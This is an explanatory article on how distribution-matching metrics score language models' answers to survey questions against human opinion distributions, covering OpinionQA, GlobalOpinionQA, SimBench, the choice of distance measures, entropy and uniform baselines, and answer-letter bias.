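# Scoring language models against public opinion: what distribution-matching metrics reward and what they miss

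## What does it mean to score a model against a population's opinions?

A distribution-matching metric measures how closely a language model's answers to opinion questions resemble those of a group of people. A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a passage; chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. For a multiple-choice survey question, researchers compare the probability the model assigns to each option with the share of the population that chose it. They average the gap between the two distributions over many questions and treat the result as evidence of how well the model represents that population. The procedure took its present form in 2023, when computer scientists used questions and respondents' answers from established opinion polls, and new studies in 2026 still follow it closely.

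In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 US adults how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel. The responses were 52% "more concerned than excited", 37% "equally concerned and excited" and 9% "more excited than concerned", with 1% giving no answer. Leaving out the non-answers and rescaling the rest gives 53.1%, 37.8% and 9.2%. These shares are the human distribution, P, for this question. The model distribution, Q, is the set of probabilities that a model gives to the same three options.

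None of the three options is correct, so an ordinary accuracy test doesn't apply. Checking whether the model picks the most popular option is also inadequate, because a model that puts 99% of its probability on "more concerned" agrees with the majority but badly misrepresents American adults, close to half of whom picked something else.

### Three kinds of pluralism

The aim of matching a population's spread of answers got its current name from *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), a paper on how AI systems could serve people who disagree with one another. Sorensen and colleagues objected that the usual training methods for alignment (making a system act in line with human intentions and values) fit a model to an average human preference and treat disagreement as noise. They proposed three ways a model could be pluralistic instead.

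- **Overton pluralism.** The response presents all the reasonable answers to a question. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the "Overton window" of political science, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable.
- **Steerable pluralism.** When someone asks the model to take on a specified perspective (a culture, a school of thought, a set of values), its response faithfully reflects that perspective.
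- **Distributional pluralism.** For a given question, the model is as likely to give each answer as a reference population is.

On the Pew question, an Overton-pluralistic reply would present the case for excitement, for concern and for mixed feelings. A steerable model, told to answer as a person who fears for their job, would answer consistently from that standpoint. A distributionally pluralistic model, asked a hundred times, would reply "more concerned" about 53 times and "more excited" about nine times. Because each reply could contain only one view, Sorensen and colleagues warn that the Overton and distributional aims may conflict.

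Sorensen and colleagues proposed distributional pluralism for fairly specific uses, such as simulating populations, piloting surveys before real respondents see them, helping to design surveys, and studying the internet as a cultural record. In each of these, the user wants to learn about the population, so the model should reproduce its disagreements faithfully. The case is weaker for other uses. Sorensen and colleagues note that random variation between answers is unwelcome where a system needs tight control, as in customer support, and that a model that matches a population's distribution of opinions will also repeat harmful ones in proportion to their popularity. They also leave open who the reference population should be for a general-purpose chatbot.

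Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, reviewed 70 works and found only 29 that stated both a pluralistic aim and an empirically grounded group of people to measure it against. Those 29 works included 18 combinations of aim and reference group for distributional pluralism, 16 for steerable pluralism and four for Overton pluralism. Overton pluralism is probably rarer partly because nobody publishes a table of all the reasonable answers to a question, whereas published tables of survey shares already exist.

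### From survey answers to a score

The calculation is short, but every step involves a choice, and two studies that choose differently can report different results for the same model.

Scoring a model against a population's opinions first requires deciding which people to compare it with, and at what date. Between August 2024 and June 2026, the share of all US adults who felt more concerned than excited about AI moved from 51% to 52%, while among adults under 30 it rose from 39% to 55%, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Over a longer period, the date matters for all adults too. A model that matched US adults perfectly in December 2022 would now score lower without having changed, because it would be off by about 15 percentage points, measured as the share of answers that would have to change.

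Studies differ widely in how many questions they use. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, pooled 20 datasets into a benchmark whose main part has 7,167 test cases. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, judged three models on a single item, how important God is in the respondent's life on a scale from 1 to 10. They chose it partly because countries differ so much on it, and partly because questions about abortion or homosexuality might have led the models to refuse. Both reasons are sensible, but a score on one item about religion is little evidence of how well a model matches opinion on taxes or immigration.

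The researcher then turns individual responses into P. Poll samples never mirror the population exactly, so pollsters give each respondent a weight, with larger weights for people from groups the sample underrepresents. If the weights add up to 1, the share for an option is the sum of the weights of everyone who chose it. The researcher also has to decide whether to include refusals and "don't know" answers, since leaving them out raises every other share. P is still an estimate. Pew Research Center puts the margin of error for its full June sample at plus or minus 1.8 percentage points, and the margin for any subgroup is wider.

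Researchers can obtain Q by reading the model's probabilities for the answer letters, sampling many replies and counting them, or asking the model to write down percentages. These elicitation methods can give quite different distributions for the same model.

The researcher then chooses a distance between P and Q. Some distances take account of the order of the options, so that "agree" is closer to "strongly agree" than "strongly disagree" is, while others treat all options as unrelated. Recent studies often use more than one distance. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) uses an order-sensitive distance for questions with ordered options and a different one for the rest. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports one distance of each kind and an equal mixture of the two.

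Last come averaging and reporting. In the common form, with d as a distance scaled to run from 0 to 1 and n as the number of questions,

score = (1/n) × Σ [1 − d(P, Q)],

where the sum runs over the questions. Each question usually counts equally, whether it concerns abortion or television habits. A large error on a few questions can therefore disappear among many small ones. Some authors report the average distance itself, in which case lower is better.

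### OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA

Two datasets set this pattern. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, which covers the United States. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), from the AI company Anthropic, introduced GlobalOpinionQA, which extends the idea across countries. The two datasets' settings differ at nearly every step.

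| | OpinionQA | GlobalOpinionQA |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,498, from 15 polls of Pew's American Trends Panel | 2,556: 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys, 353 from the World Values Survey |
| Reference populations | US adults overall and 60 demographic groups | National populations |
| Human distribution | Responses with survey weights | Share of a country's respondents choosing each option |
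| Model distribution | Probabilities of the answer letters | Probabilities of the answer options |
| Refusals | Separate comparison | "Don't know" or refusal among the options where the survey lists it |
| Score per question | 1 − Wasserstein distance / (N − 1), for N options | 1 − Jensen–Shannon distance |
| Models | Nine, from OpenAI and AI21 Labs | One, from Anthropic |

Santurkar and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance because most of their answer options have an order. They numbered the options 1, 2, 3 and so on, and measured how far probability would have to move along this scale to turn one distribution into the other. Dividing by N − 1, the greatest possible distance for N options, keeps the score between 0 and 1. They placed a hedging option at the end of a list, such as "about the same", at the average of the other options' positions. Under this rule, "equally concerned and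 excited" would lie halfway between excitement and concern, although Pew lists it last.

Each of the 60 demographic groups resembled the American public more than any of the nine models did. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. Further training on human feedback, in which the developer adjusts a model towards the replies that people rate highly, made OpenAI's models less representative overall. Models trained only on internet text best matched moderates and people on lower incomes, whereas OpenAI's feedback-trained models leaned towards liberal, well-educated and wealthier respondents. Every model matched some groups poorly, including widowed people and those aged 65 or over.

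Santurkar and colleagues also tried to steer the models by describing a group in the prompt or telling the model to pretend to be a member. They used 500 contentious questions and 22 groups, and kept the best of three prompts for each question. Most models moved somewhat closer to the group, but the gaps between well-matched and badly matched groups remained. The models also didn't match the same groups on every topic, and some generally liberal models expressed conservative views on religion.

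GlobalOpinionQA found a similar pattern across a wider range of countries. When asked the questions as written, Anthropic's model gave answers closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make its answers closest to those of speakers of those languages. Asking it how someone from a particular country would respond did shift its answers towards that country's.

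Individual questions are more revealing than the averages here. When people had to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians chose the economy; the model gave that option a probability of 1.35%. About 31% of Russians said sex between unmarried adults was "morally unacceptable", and 42.1% said it was "morally acceptable". The model gave "unacceptable" very little probability by default, but when prompted to answer as a Russian, it gave 73.9% to "unacceptable" and 0.5% to "acceptable". Durmus and colleagues therefore did not treat the improved country scores as proof that the model understood those countries, and pointed to superficial associations as a possible cause.

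Both teams limited what they claimed for their scores. Santurkar and colleagues offered theirs as a probe for finding failures, "not as a benchmark that should be indiscriminately optimized". They wrote that matching the US population exactly might be undesirable, and that a multiple-choice result might not carry over to open conversation. Durmus and colleagues wanted to detect perspectives that a model under- or over-represents, and made no claim about the ideal level of representation. They pointed out that the surveys were not designed for language models, which limits how valid they are as measures of one. A national average also hides disagreement within the country.

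### Entropy and the baseline

One model tested on OpinionQA, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. Such a distribution has low entropy, a measure of how evenly answers are spread. Entropy is zero when everyone gives the same answer and highest when all options are equally likely. The human answers to the Pew question have an entropy of 1.33 bits, out of a maximum of 1.58 for three options. A model that put 99% on one option and split the rest would have less than 0.1 bits.

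Low entropy in a model's answers is a fault only on questions that divide the population. Sorensen and colleagues compared several models before and after alignment training and found that entropy usually fell while the distance from human answers grew. For Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the Jensen–Shannon distance from US answers on GlobalOpinionQA rose from 0.37 to 0.53. Hu and colleagues later found that training a model to follow instructions helped on questions where people largely agree but hurt on questions where they are divided.

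Scores are also hard to interpret without a baseline, which shows what a very simple method would have scored. In OpinionQA's published results by income and political ideology, every score for every model falls between 0.66 and 0.83. Some of text-davinci-003's scores were about 0.7, which is near the bottom of that range but may look respectable on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual comparison is the uniform baseline, which gives every option the same probability and so uses no information about anybody.

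SimBench builds this baseline into its scale. A uniform answer scores 0 and a perfect match scores 100:

S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U)).

U is the uniform distribution, and TVD is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. Suppose a model gives 65% to "more concerned", 30% to "equally" and 5% to "more excited". Its distance from the Pew shares is 0.12 and the uniform distribution's is 0.24, so the score is about 51. Hu and colleagues actually divide by the average uniform distance over a whole dataset, because a question with evenly divided answers would otherwise make the denominator zero. The best of the 45 models they tested in 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80. Ten models scored below zero, which means they did worse than giving every option equal probability.

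Entropy and the baseline are connected because a population with high entropy lies close to the uniform distribution. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) ranks 66 countries and regions by how well their World Values Survey answers match the percentages that one open model, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, writes down when it isn't told to represent a particular country. Mongolia comes second because answers there happen to be spread almost evenly over the options, which is a reason that has little to do with Mongolian culture.

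### Estimating opinion and judging a model

Researchers use these scores for two purposes that call for different evidence. The first is descriptive, as when a polling firm or social scientist wants to know what a population thinks and hopes a model can estimate it cheaply. P is then what the model has to predict, and a smaller distance means a better prediction, whatever one thinks of the opinions.

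*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach with 59 Pew questions on economics. It separates two tasks that earlier studies had not distinguished. In emulation, the model answers as one respondent after another, and the researcher adds up the replies. In estimation, the model states the population's percentages directly. When estimating, Claude Opus 4.6 had an average total variation distance of 0.142, about half the uniform baseline's 0.271. Three smaller open models were better at emulation before post-training (the tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant) than after it, but even before it their distances were 0.248 to 0.274, barely different from the baseline. A model can therefore report Americans' opinions fairly accurately without being good at simulating a sample of Americans.

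The second purpose is to evaluate the model, with the distance treated as a defect and called misalignment, bias or lack of representativeness. In *Mind the Gap*, Shankar, S P and colleagues (2026) applied OpinionQA's method to Pew surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories. GPT-4o-Mini scored 95.2% for representativeness on non-religious questions and about 90.2% on religious ones, and they interpreted the drop as a failure to represent religious viewpoints. Czolgowski and Iyasele call the distance bias and trained a model to reduce it. They describe OpinionQA's normalised Wasserstein score as the standard metric in the field. A short round of extra training on the five groups that a Polish model matched worst cut its measured bias by 16.8%. The worst-matched groups were then elderly Chinese instead of elderly Americans.

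Evaluating a model by how closely it matches a population's opinions, unlike merely describing the match, assumes that the model ought to answer as the population does. No survey can establish that. Santurkar and colleagues declined to assume it in 2023, but a year later Sorensen and colleagues argued that it may often be desirable to increase a model's pluralism as well as measure it. Their argument is strongest where a model stands in for a population. It is much harder to see why a person who asks a chatbot one question about AI should get an enthusiastic answer one time in eleven because that is the national share.

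The two purposes are easy to confuse. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) aims to estimate national opinion where no survey exists, which is a descriptive task, yet it describes a lower distance as better alignment. The method divides a country into demographic groups, generates several viewpoints for each, and combines the resulting answer distributions. On 28,763 country–question pairs from GlobalOpinionQA, it predicted survey results better than an earlier method, cutting the Jensen–Shannon distance by 12.8% to 24.5% depending on the model. But the best version weighted all groups equally, and it beat the version that weighted them by their estimated share of the population. Wu and colleagues found that the model made larger errors on the groups with more weight, so reducing their weight improved the estimate. Equal weighting is useful for forecasting, but it would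 be hard to defend as a way of representing a country's people, even though it improves the score.

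## What does each distance measure count as a close match?

Wu and colleagues reported gains of 12.8% to 24.5% over the earlier method, measured by Jensen–Shannon distance. When they scored the same predictions with a Wasserstein distance, the gains were 5.3% to 14.9%. The ranges differ because the two distances give different weight to each kind of error, and the new method reduced some kinds more than others.

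To see how the measures differ, suppose 60% of people agree with a statement, 30% are neutral and 10% disagree, so P = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Three models answer the same question.

- Model B gives (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). It has 20 percentage points too few on "agree" and 20 too many on "neutral".
- Model C gives (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). It has the same shortfall on "agree", but the surplus is on "disagree".
- Model D gives (0.7, 0.3, 0.0). It is only 10 points out, but it gives no probability to "disagree".

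### Total variation and Wasserstein distance

In symbols, total variation distance is

TVD(P, Q) = ½ × Σ |P(i) − Q(i)|,

where i runs over the answer options. The halving is there because every point missing from one option turns up on another and would otherwise count twice. The result is the share of answers that would have to change, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. For B it is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2 + 0) = 0.2, for C it is ½ × (0.2 + 0 + 0.2) = 0.2, and for D it is ½ × (0.1 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.1. D is the closest match. Total variation penalises the amount of misplaced probability, wherever it went and however popular the option was.

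Wasserstein distance also takes account of how far the probability has to travel. If the options lie on a scale with one unit between neighbours, the formula is

W(P, Q) = Σ |F_P(i) − F_Q(i)|,

where F(i) is the combined share of option i and all the options before it, and the sum runs over every option except the last. The cumulative human shares are 0.6 and 0.9. B's are 0.4 and 0.9, which gives 0.2 + 0 = 0.2. C's are 0.4 and 0.7, which gives 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. D's are 0.7 and 1.0, which gives 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The distance runs from 0 to N − 1 for N options, so the maximum here is 2. It penalises errors in proportion to the number of steps between the wrong answer and the right one, and by this measure B and D tie. Some papers call it the earth mover's distance.

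Santurkar and colleagues illustrate the difference with a four-point scale on which everyone in a survey answers "a great deal". One model puts all its probability on "a fair amount", the neighbouring option, and another puts all of it on "not at all". Total variation is 1 for both models, although the second model's answer is the opposite of the public's. Wasserstein distance is 1 for the first model and 3 for the second.

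*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) points out that total variation is itself a Wasserstein distance, one that gives the same weight to moving an answer to any other option. The two measures differ in how they weight these moves.

### Kullback–Leibler and Jensen–Shannon divergence

Kullback–Leibler divergence compares shares by their ratio instead of their difference:

KL(P||Q) = Σ P(i) × log [P(i) / Q(i)].

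With base-2 logarithms, KL(P||Q) is the average number of extra bits per answer needed to record people's answers in a code designed for the model's distribution. It ranges from 0 to infinity. For B it is 0.6 × log(0.6/0.4) + 0.3 × log(0.3/0.5) + 0, or about 0.13 bits. For C it is about 0.19. For D it is infinite, because the term for "disagree" divides 0.1 by zero. KL(P||Q) penalises a model for giving too little probability to answers that people chose, and the penalty grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

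Researchers can avoid the infinity by replacing zeros with a small number, but then the result depends on which number they choose. If D gave "disagree" a probability of 0.001, taken from "agree", its divergence would be 0.53 bits, but with a probability of 0.000001 it would be 1.53 bits. A zero may also occur only because the researcher sampled too few replies to see a rare one.

Swapping the two distributions gives a different quantity:

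KL(Q||P) = Σ Q(i) × log [Q(i) / P(i)].

This version also runs from 0 to infinity, but it penalises a model for favouring answers that few people gave. It is about 0.13 for B, 0.24 for C and 0.16 for D, so D moves from last place to second. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) warns that reversing the direction could change the conclusion about whether a model represents people's opinions. Readers therefore need to know which direction a paper used when it reports "the KL divergence".

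Jensen–Shannon divergence treats the two distributions alike. It compares each with their midpoint, M = ½ × (P + Q), and averages the results:

JS(P, Q) = ½ × KL(P||M) + ½ × KL(Q||M).

The midpoint is above zero wherever either distribution is, so the divergence is always finite. In bits, it ranges from 0 to 1. B's midpoint is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), and its two parts, 0.033 and 0.032, average about 0.033. C's midpoint is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and its parts, 0.058 and 0.047, average 0.052. D's midpoint is (0.65, 0.3, 0.05), and its parts, 0.031 and 0.075, average 0.053. The measure penalises relative changes, so an error of a given size adds more to the divergence when it falls on a small share than on a large one. The penalty for a missing answer is limited, though. If a share p of people chose an option and the model left it out, that option adds p/2 bits. The missing "disagree" therefore accounts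 for 0.05 of D's 0.053 bits.

The Jensen–Shannon distance is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) compared models with 100 people's judgements on whether one sentence follows from another. It used the distance as its main measure because the distance is symmetric, bounded and a metric in the mathematical sense. Kullback–Leibler divergence is neither symmetric nor bounded.

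| Measure | B | C | D | Closest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | D |
| Wasserstein, unit steps | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | B and D |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence, bits | 0.033 | 0.052 | 0.053 | B |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.181 | 0.229 | 0.230 | B |
| KL from P to Q, bits | 0.13 | 0.19 | infinite | B |
| KL from Q to P, bits | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.16 | B |

### Why the three models change places

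B and C are equally far from the public by total variation, but C is twice as far as B by Wasserstein distance. They differ only because Wasserstein distance takes the order of the options into account, and a hostile reply is two steps from agreement while a neutral reply is one.

Jensen–Shannon and Kullback–Leibler divergence also rank B ahead of C, although neither formula uses the order of the answers. C scores worse because it raises a share from 0.1 to 0.3, a larger proportional increase than B's, from 0.3 to 0.5. If the human shares for "neutral" and "disagree" were swapped, so that P = (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), and the models made the same 20-point errors, the Jensen–Shannon ranking would reverse, with 0.052 for B and 0.033 for C. The Wasserstein distances would still be 0.2 and 0.4. Jensen–Shannon and Wasserstein gave the same ranking in the original example only because the least popular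 answer happened to be at the end of the scale.

D is the hardest case because its shares are the most accurate in total, yet they leave out the answers of one person in ten. Wu and Bodhwani give a similar example and conclude that a single divergence score cannot identify which opinions a model misses. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), which compares models with national results from the World Values Survey, addresses this by reporting two numbers. The L1 distance, which is twice the total variation, shows the overall gap. A Kullback–Leibler divergence shows where a model gives too little weight to answers that a significant number of people chose.

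D can be the best or the worst of the three, depending on its use. For a newspaper that needs a headline figure for agreement, D's 70% is better than the 40% from B or C, but D is unsuitable for a ministry that wants to know whether a policy has opponents.

### How one comparison produces several numbers

Even after choosing a distance, a researcher has further decisions to make, and papers don't always report them.

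The abbreviation JSD is often confusing because some authors use it for the divergence and others for its square root, the distance. The value also depends on the base of the logarithm. B's result is 0.033 as a divergence in bits, 0.023 as a divergence with natural logarithms, 0.181 as a distance in base 2 and 0.151 as a distance with natural logarithms. Wu and colleagues use natural logarithms, so their greatest possible distance is 0.83, compared with 1 in base 2. Shankar and colleagues define their measure as the divergence but describe a chart of their results as showing distances. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025), a study of the models that developers use to score replies during training, states in a footnote that JSD refers to the distance.

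Taking the square root of a divergence to get a distance can change which model is ahead when scores are averaged over more than one question, though changing the base of the logarithm never does. If one model has a divergence of 0.04 on each of two questions, and another has 0 on one and 0.09 on the other, the first model has the lower average divergence (0.04 against 0.045) but the higher average distance (0.20 against 0.15). The order reverses because averaging divergences gives a few large failures more weight than averaging distances does.

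Wasserstein results depend on whether the researcher divides by the length of the scale. Grief-Albert and colleagues do not. On their four-option questions, Claude Opus 4.6 had an average distance of 0.267 when estimating, less than half the uniform baseline's 0.582. Dividing by 3 and subtracting from 1, as in OpinionQA's convention, turns the same distances into scores of 0.91 and 0.81, which look much more alike.

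Division also makes scores depend on the number of options. If a model places 20% of the answers one step away from where they belong, the normalised distance is 0.1 on a three-point scale and 0.022 on a ten-point scale. This is reasonable if a step on the longer scale represents a smaller difference of opinion, but models will still tend to score higher on a survey with many ten-point questions than on one with many three-point questions.

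Wasserstein distance makes no sense for options without an order, such as political parties, but the formula still produces a number. If the options in the running example were three parties, their order would be arbitrary, and swapping the second and third would change the scores. B's distance would become 0.4 and C's 0.2, the reverse of before, and D's would fall to 0.1. Wu and colleagues classify 59.3% of GlobalOpinionQA's questions as ordered, so this problem affects about four in ten.

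Choosing the distance question by question avoids this. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* uses Wasserstein distance for ordered options and total variation for the rest, while *Reward Model Perspectives* pairs Wasserstein with Jensen–Shannon distance. This is the better practice, but averaging across questions then mixes two scales. B's error is 0.10 by normalised Wasserstein distance and 0.18 by Jensen–Shannon distance, so a topic with more unordered questions can look harder for a model only because the measure has changed. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* averages the two distances equally, which gives 0.14 for B, 0.21 for C and 0.16 for D in the running example. The combined score no longer shows that D is missing an answer while C has one at the wrong end of the scale.

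Dropping "don't know" replies and refusals can hide how often a model avoids a question. Suppose 10% of people say "don't know" and a model does so half the time, but otherwise divides its answers as the public does. Total variation is 0.4 if "don't know" counts as an option, but 0, a perfect score, if the researcher drops it and rescales the rest. Santurkar and colleagues guard against this by comparing refusal rates separately. Grief-Albert and colleagues drop refusals from the human data and rescale. Wu and colleagues remove "don't know" and "refused" before computing the Wasserstein distance, because these replies have no place on a scale. Part of any difference between their two measures could therefore come from removing these replies.

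### Averaging over unequal questions

Some questions are also harder to do well on than others. The uniform baseline is close to the public's answers when opinion is evenly divided and far from them when nearly everyone agrees. A plain average across questions ignores this difference, and corrections for it can go wrong.

Average total variation distance and SimBench score can give opposite results on whether simulated answers beat a uniform baseline. Łajewska, Davidson and colleagues (2026), in *RADIUS*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer surveys as 1,000 personas, invented people built from real behavioural data. On a Pew survey about food and medicine, personas based on shopping records had an average total variation distance of 0.33 from the public, slightly better than the uniform baseline's 0.37. Yet their SimBench score was −9.0, which should mean they did worse than that baseline.

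Dividing one average by the other would have given about +11. Łajewska and colleagues probably computed the ratio for each question and then averaged. If the model's distance is 0.20 and the baseline's is 0.40 on one question, the score is 50. If they are 0.15 and 0.05 on another, the score is −200. These scores average −75, but the ratio of the average distances gives +22. A single question on which people are evenly divided can outweigh a much larger success on another question. SimBench's own method avoids this by dividing by a dataset-wide average.

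An average score also depends on what is averaged. Wu and colleagues average over country–question pairs drawn from only 2,088 questions, so a question asked in 40 countries counts 40 times as much as one asked in a single country. Wu and Bodhwani note that a study can legitimately pool all observations, weight groups equally or report the worst group, and that the choice should follow from the claim the study makes.

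### Does the choice change published conclusions?

*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) lists 25 earlier studies that gave surveys to language models. Sixteen of them name a measure for comparing the answers with a reference, and these studies use eight kinds of measure in total. The most common is plain accuracy.

Libovický then put 143 questions from the World Values Survey to four small open models in English, German and Czech, and compared their answers with those of people in six countries. He used two common measures, mean squared difference, which compares the model's average answer with the population's, and Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the full distributions. The correlation between the two measures was 0.465 overall, 0.832 for Mistral's model and only 0.276 for Meta's LLaMA 3. Ranking the results instead of using their exact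 values raised the overall correlation to 0.717, so a few extreme divergences probably explain part of the mismatch. For LLaMA 3, even the rank correlation was only 0.389.

Two different distributions can have the same average. If half a population answers 1 and half answers 9, a model that always answers 5 has a mean squared difference of zero. Libovický's comparison is therefore a harsher test of whether measures agree than a comparison between two of the distances defined above, which all use the full distribution. Still, the choice of measure has a large effect in practice. When LLaMA 3 gave bare scores, sampling its answers instead of always taking the most likely one brought it closer to Americans by mean squared difference (from 0.098 to 0.073) but took it further away by divergence (from 1.71 to 2.99).

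Libovický also provides a way to judge whether a given value is large, which *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* found missing from earlier work. He measured the gaps between countries, and the widest, between Germany and Iran, was 0.069 by mean squared difference and 0.44 by divergence. When LLaMA 3 reasoned before answering and Libovický sampled its replies, its gaps from Americans were 0.059 and 1.47. The model was therefore closer to Americans than Germans are to Iranians by mean squared difference, which compares averages, but more than three times as far away by divergence, which compares distributions.

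Grief-Albert and colleagues found that models without post-training were better at emulation than post-trained models in every comparison, under both total variation and Wasserstein distance. Models without post-training beat the uniform baseline in 20 of 21 comparisons by Wasserstein distance but in only 11 of 21 by total variation, which suggests that much of their misplaced probability fell on options near the right ones.

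On average, which way of using a model scores better can also depend on the distance. Two of the three models before post-training, Qwen3-14B and the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, came closer to the public by total variation when they estimated percentages directly (0.236 against 0.263 for Qwen, and 0.223 against 0.274 for Olmo). By Wasserstein distance, both came closer when they emulated respondents instead (0.457 against 0.492, and 0.443 against 0.460).

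A measure's sensitivity to rare answers can also change how models rank. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) asked six models to reproduce a survey of 20 security analysts. The models looked close to the analysts by Jensen–Shannon divergence. Chi-square divergence, which divides each squared difference by the option's share, produced "a markedly different ranking" and large mismatches for most models. The researchers attribute this to models giving too much probability to rare options. That may be right, but in a sample of 20 a rare option can be one person's answer, so a measure that magnifies errors on rare options also magnifies the effect of who happened to take part.

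Wu and colleagues provide the best evidence that a ranking of methods can hold across distance measures. With each of four language models, their method beat all three baselines that used no survey answers for training, under Jensen–Shannon distance, Wasserstein distance and a combination that picks the distance to suit the question. The order among the baselines was less stable. With Mistral-7B on the full dataset, simply asking the model about a country beat the earlier method by Jensen–Shannon distance, 0.322 to 0.329, but lost to it by Wasserstein distance, 0.254 to 0.249. Differences this small reflect the choice of measure more than the quality of the methods, so a paper that reports one as an improvement should show that it holds under another distance measure.

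A model can score as a close match on several distances and still get the most popular answer wrong, because none of them measures whether the most popular answer is the same. In an example from Łajewska and colleagues, people split 57% to 43% on whether they limit the sugar they eat, while simulated respondents split 34% to 66%. The majority answer was reversed, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence was only 0.03 and the total variation distance 0.23.

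Łajewska and colleagues then reproduced another team's model, trained on World Values Survey answers, to see how often this happens. The training reduced total variation on 82.5% of questions. On 45.9% of those questions, the model's top answer still differed from the public's, even though they counted any answer statistically tied for first place as correct.

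## Does a good score show resemblance to a group, or only evenly spread answers?

A model can score well against a population it has learned nothing about by giving every option nearly the same probability. This works best when opinion is evenly divided. Suppose a model gives each option a probability of 0.5 on every two-option question. If one group splits 50–50 on a question and another splits 90–10, the total variation distance is 0 for the first group and 0.4 for the second. The model seems to represent the first group perfectly and the second badly, but the difference comes entirely from how evenly each group is divided.

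### How entropy gets into the score

Kullback–Leibler divergence makes the link exact. If the uniform distribution U gives each of k options a probability of 1/k, then

KL(P||U) = Σ P(i) × log [P(i) / (1/k)] = Σ P(i) × log P(i) + log k × Σ P(i).

The human shares add up to 1, so the last term is simply log k. The term before it is the entropy of the human answers, H(P), with a minus sign. Therefore

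KL(P||U) = log k − H(P).

The highest entropy that k options allow is log k, so the divergence is this maximum minus the group's entropy. On Pew's question about AI, the divergence is 1.58 − 1.33 = 0.25 bits. For the two groups above, it is 0 and 0.53 bits.

Real models are rarely exactly uniform, but nearly uniform models behave in much the same way. Suppose a model answers "yes" with a probability of 0.52, while 45% of one group and 80% of another answer "yes". The model and the second group both lean towards "yes", and the first group leans towards "no". Yet the model's distance from the second group is 0.28, four times its distance of 0.07 from the first, so by this measure it represents the first group better.

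Even answers can also beat an informed guess. Suppose people split 65–35 on every question in a survey, with the majority sometimes on one side and sometimes on the other. A model puts 0.9 on one option each time and picks the majority's side on 75% of questions. When it picks correctly, its error is 0.9 − 0.65 = 0.25. When it picks wrongly, it gives the majority's answer only 0.1, and its error is 0.55. The average is

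0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.55 = 0.325.

The coin-flip model's error is 0.15 on every question, less than half as much. Even a model that favored the majority answer every time would score worse than the coin-flip model if it still gave that answer a probability of 0.9.

The informed model scores worse than the coin flip because it is overconfident. If it put 0.65 on its chosen option, its average error would fall to 0.075, half the coin flip's. Confident answers do well where people mostly agree. On questions that split 95–5, the original model would have an average error of 0.25, compared with 0.45 for the coin flip. Their errors are equal when the majority is about 77%, so which model looks more representative can depend on the mix of questions in the survey.

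### The census experiment

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, revised 2024) tested whether published scores reflected resemblance to a group or only evenly spread answers. It covers 43 models, from small systems such as GPT-2 to GPT-4. As a description of models, the results are now mainly of historical interest, but they changed how researchers interpret the scores.

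The researchers took 25 multiple-choice questions from the 2019 American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. The questions cover facts about people, such as sex, education, health insurance, employment and income, rather than opinions. The human data come from about 3.2 million people. As in OpinionQA, the researchers obtained Q from the probabilities of the answer letters.

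With the options in their original order, the spread (entropy) of a model's answers depended little on the question. Americans divide almost evenly by sex, whereas nearly everyone answers "no" when asked whether they gave birth in the past 12 months. A given model's answers had similar entropy on both questions, and entropy rose with model size.

The main cause was a preference for particular letters. Dominguez-Olmedo and his co-authors shuffled the options and measured how much probability each model gave to whichever one was labeled A. With k options, an unbiased model would give it 1/k. Every model was substantially biased. The bias was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer (parameters are the numbers that training adjusts), some of which chose A almost regardless of what it stood for. Models trained to follow instructions were about as biased as base models, which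 have had no such training.

The researchers also shuffled letters and positions separately on base models and found that the letter usually mattered more than being first in the list. They suspected that models favour A because it often begins an English sentence. When they replaced B with I, which begins sentences even more often, small models switched to I. Less distinctive letters such as R, S and N reduced the letter bias somewhat but made the position bias worse. Such biases can reverse a conclusion about representation. GPT-2 could seem to represent a population with far too many women or far too few, depending on whether "male" or "female" was listed first.

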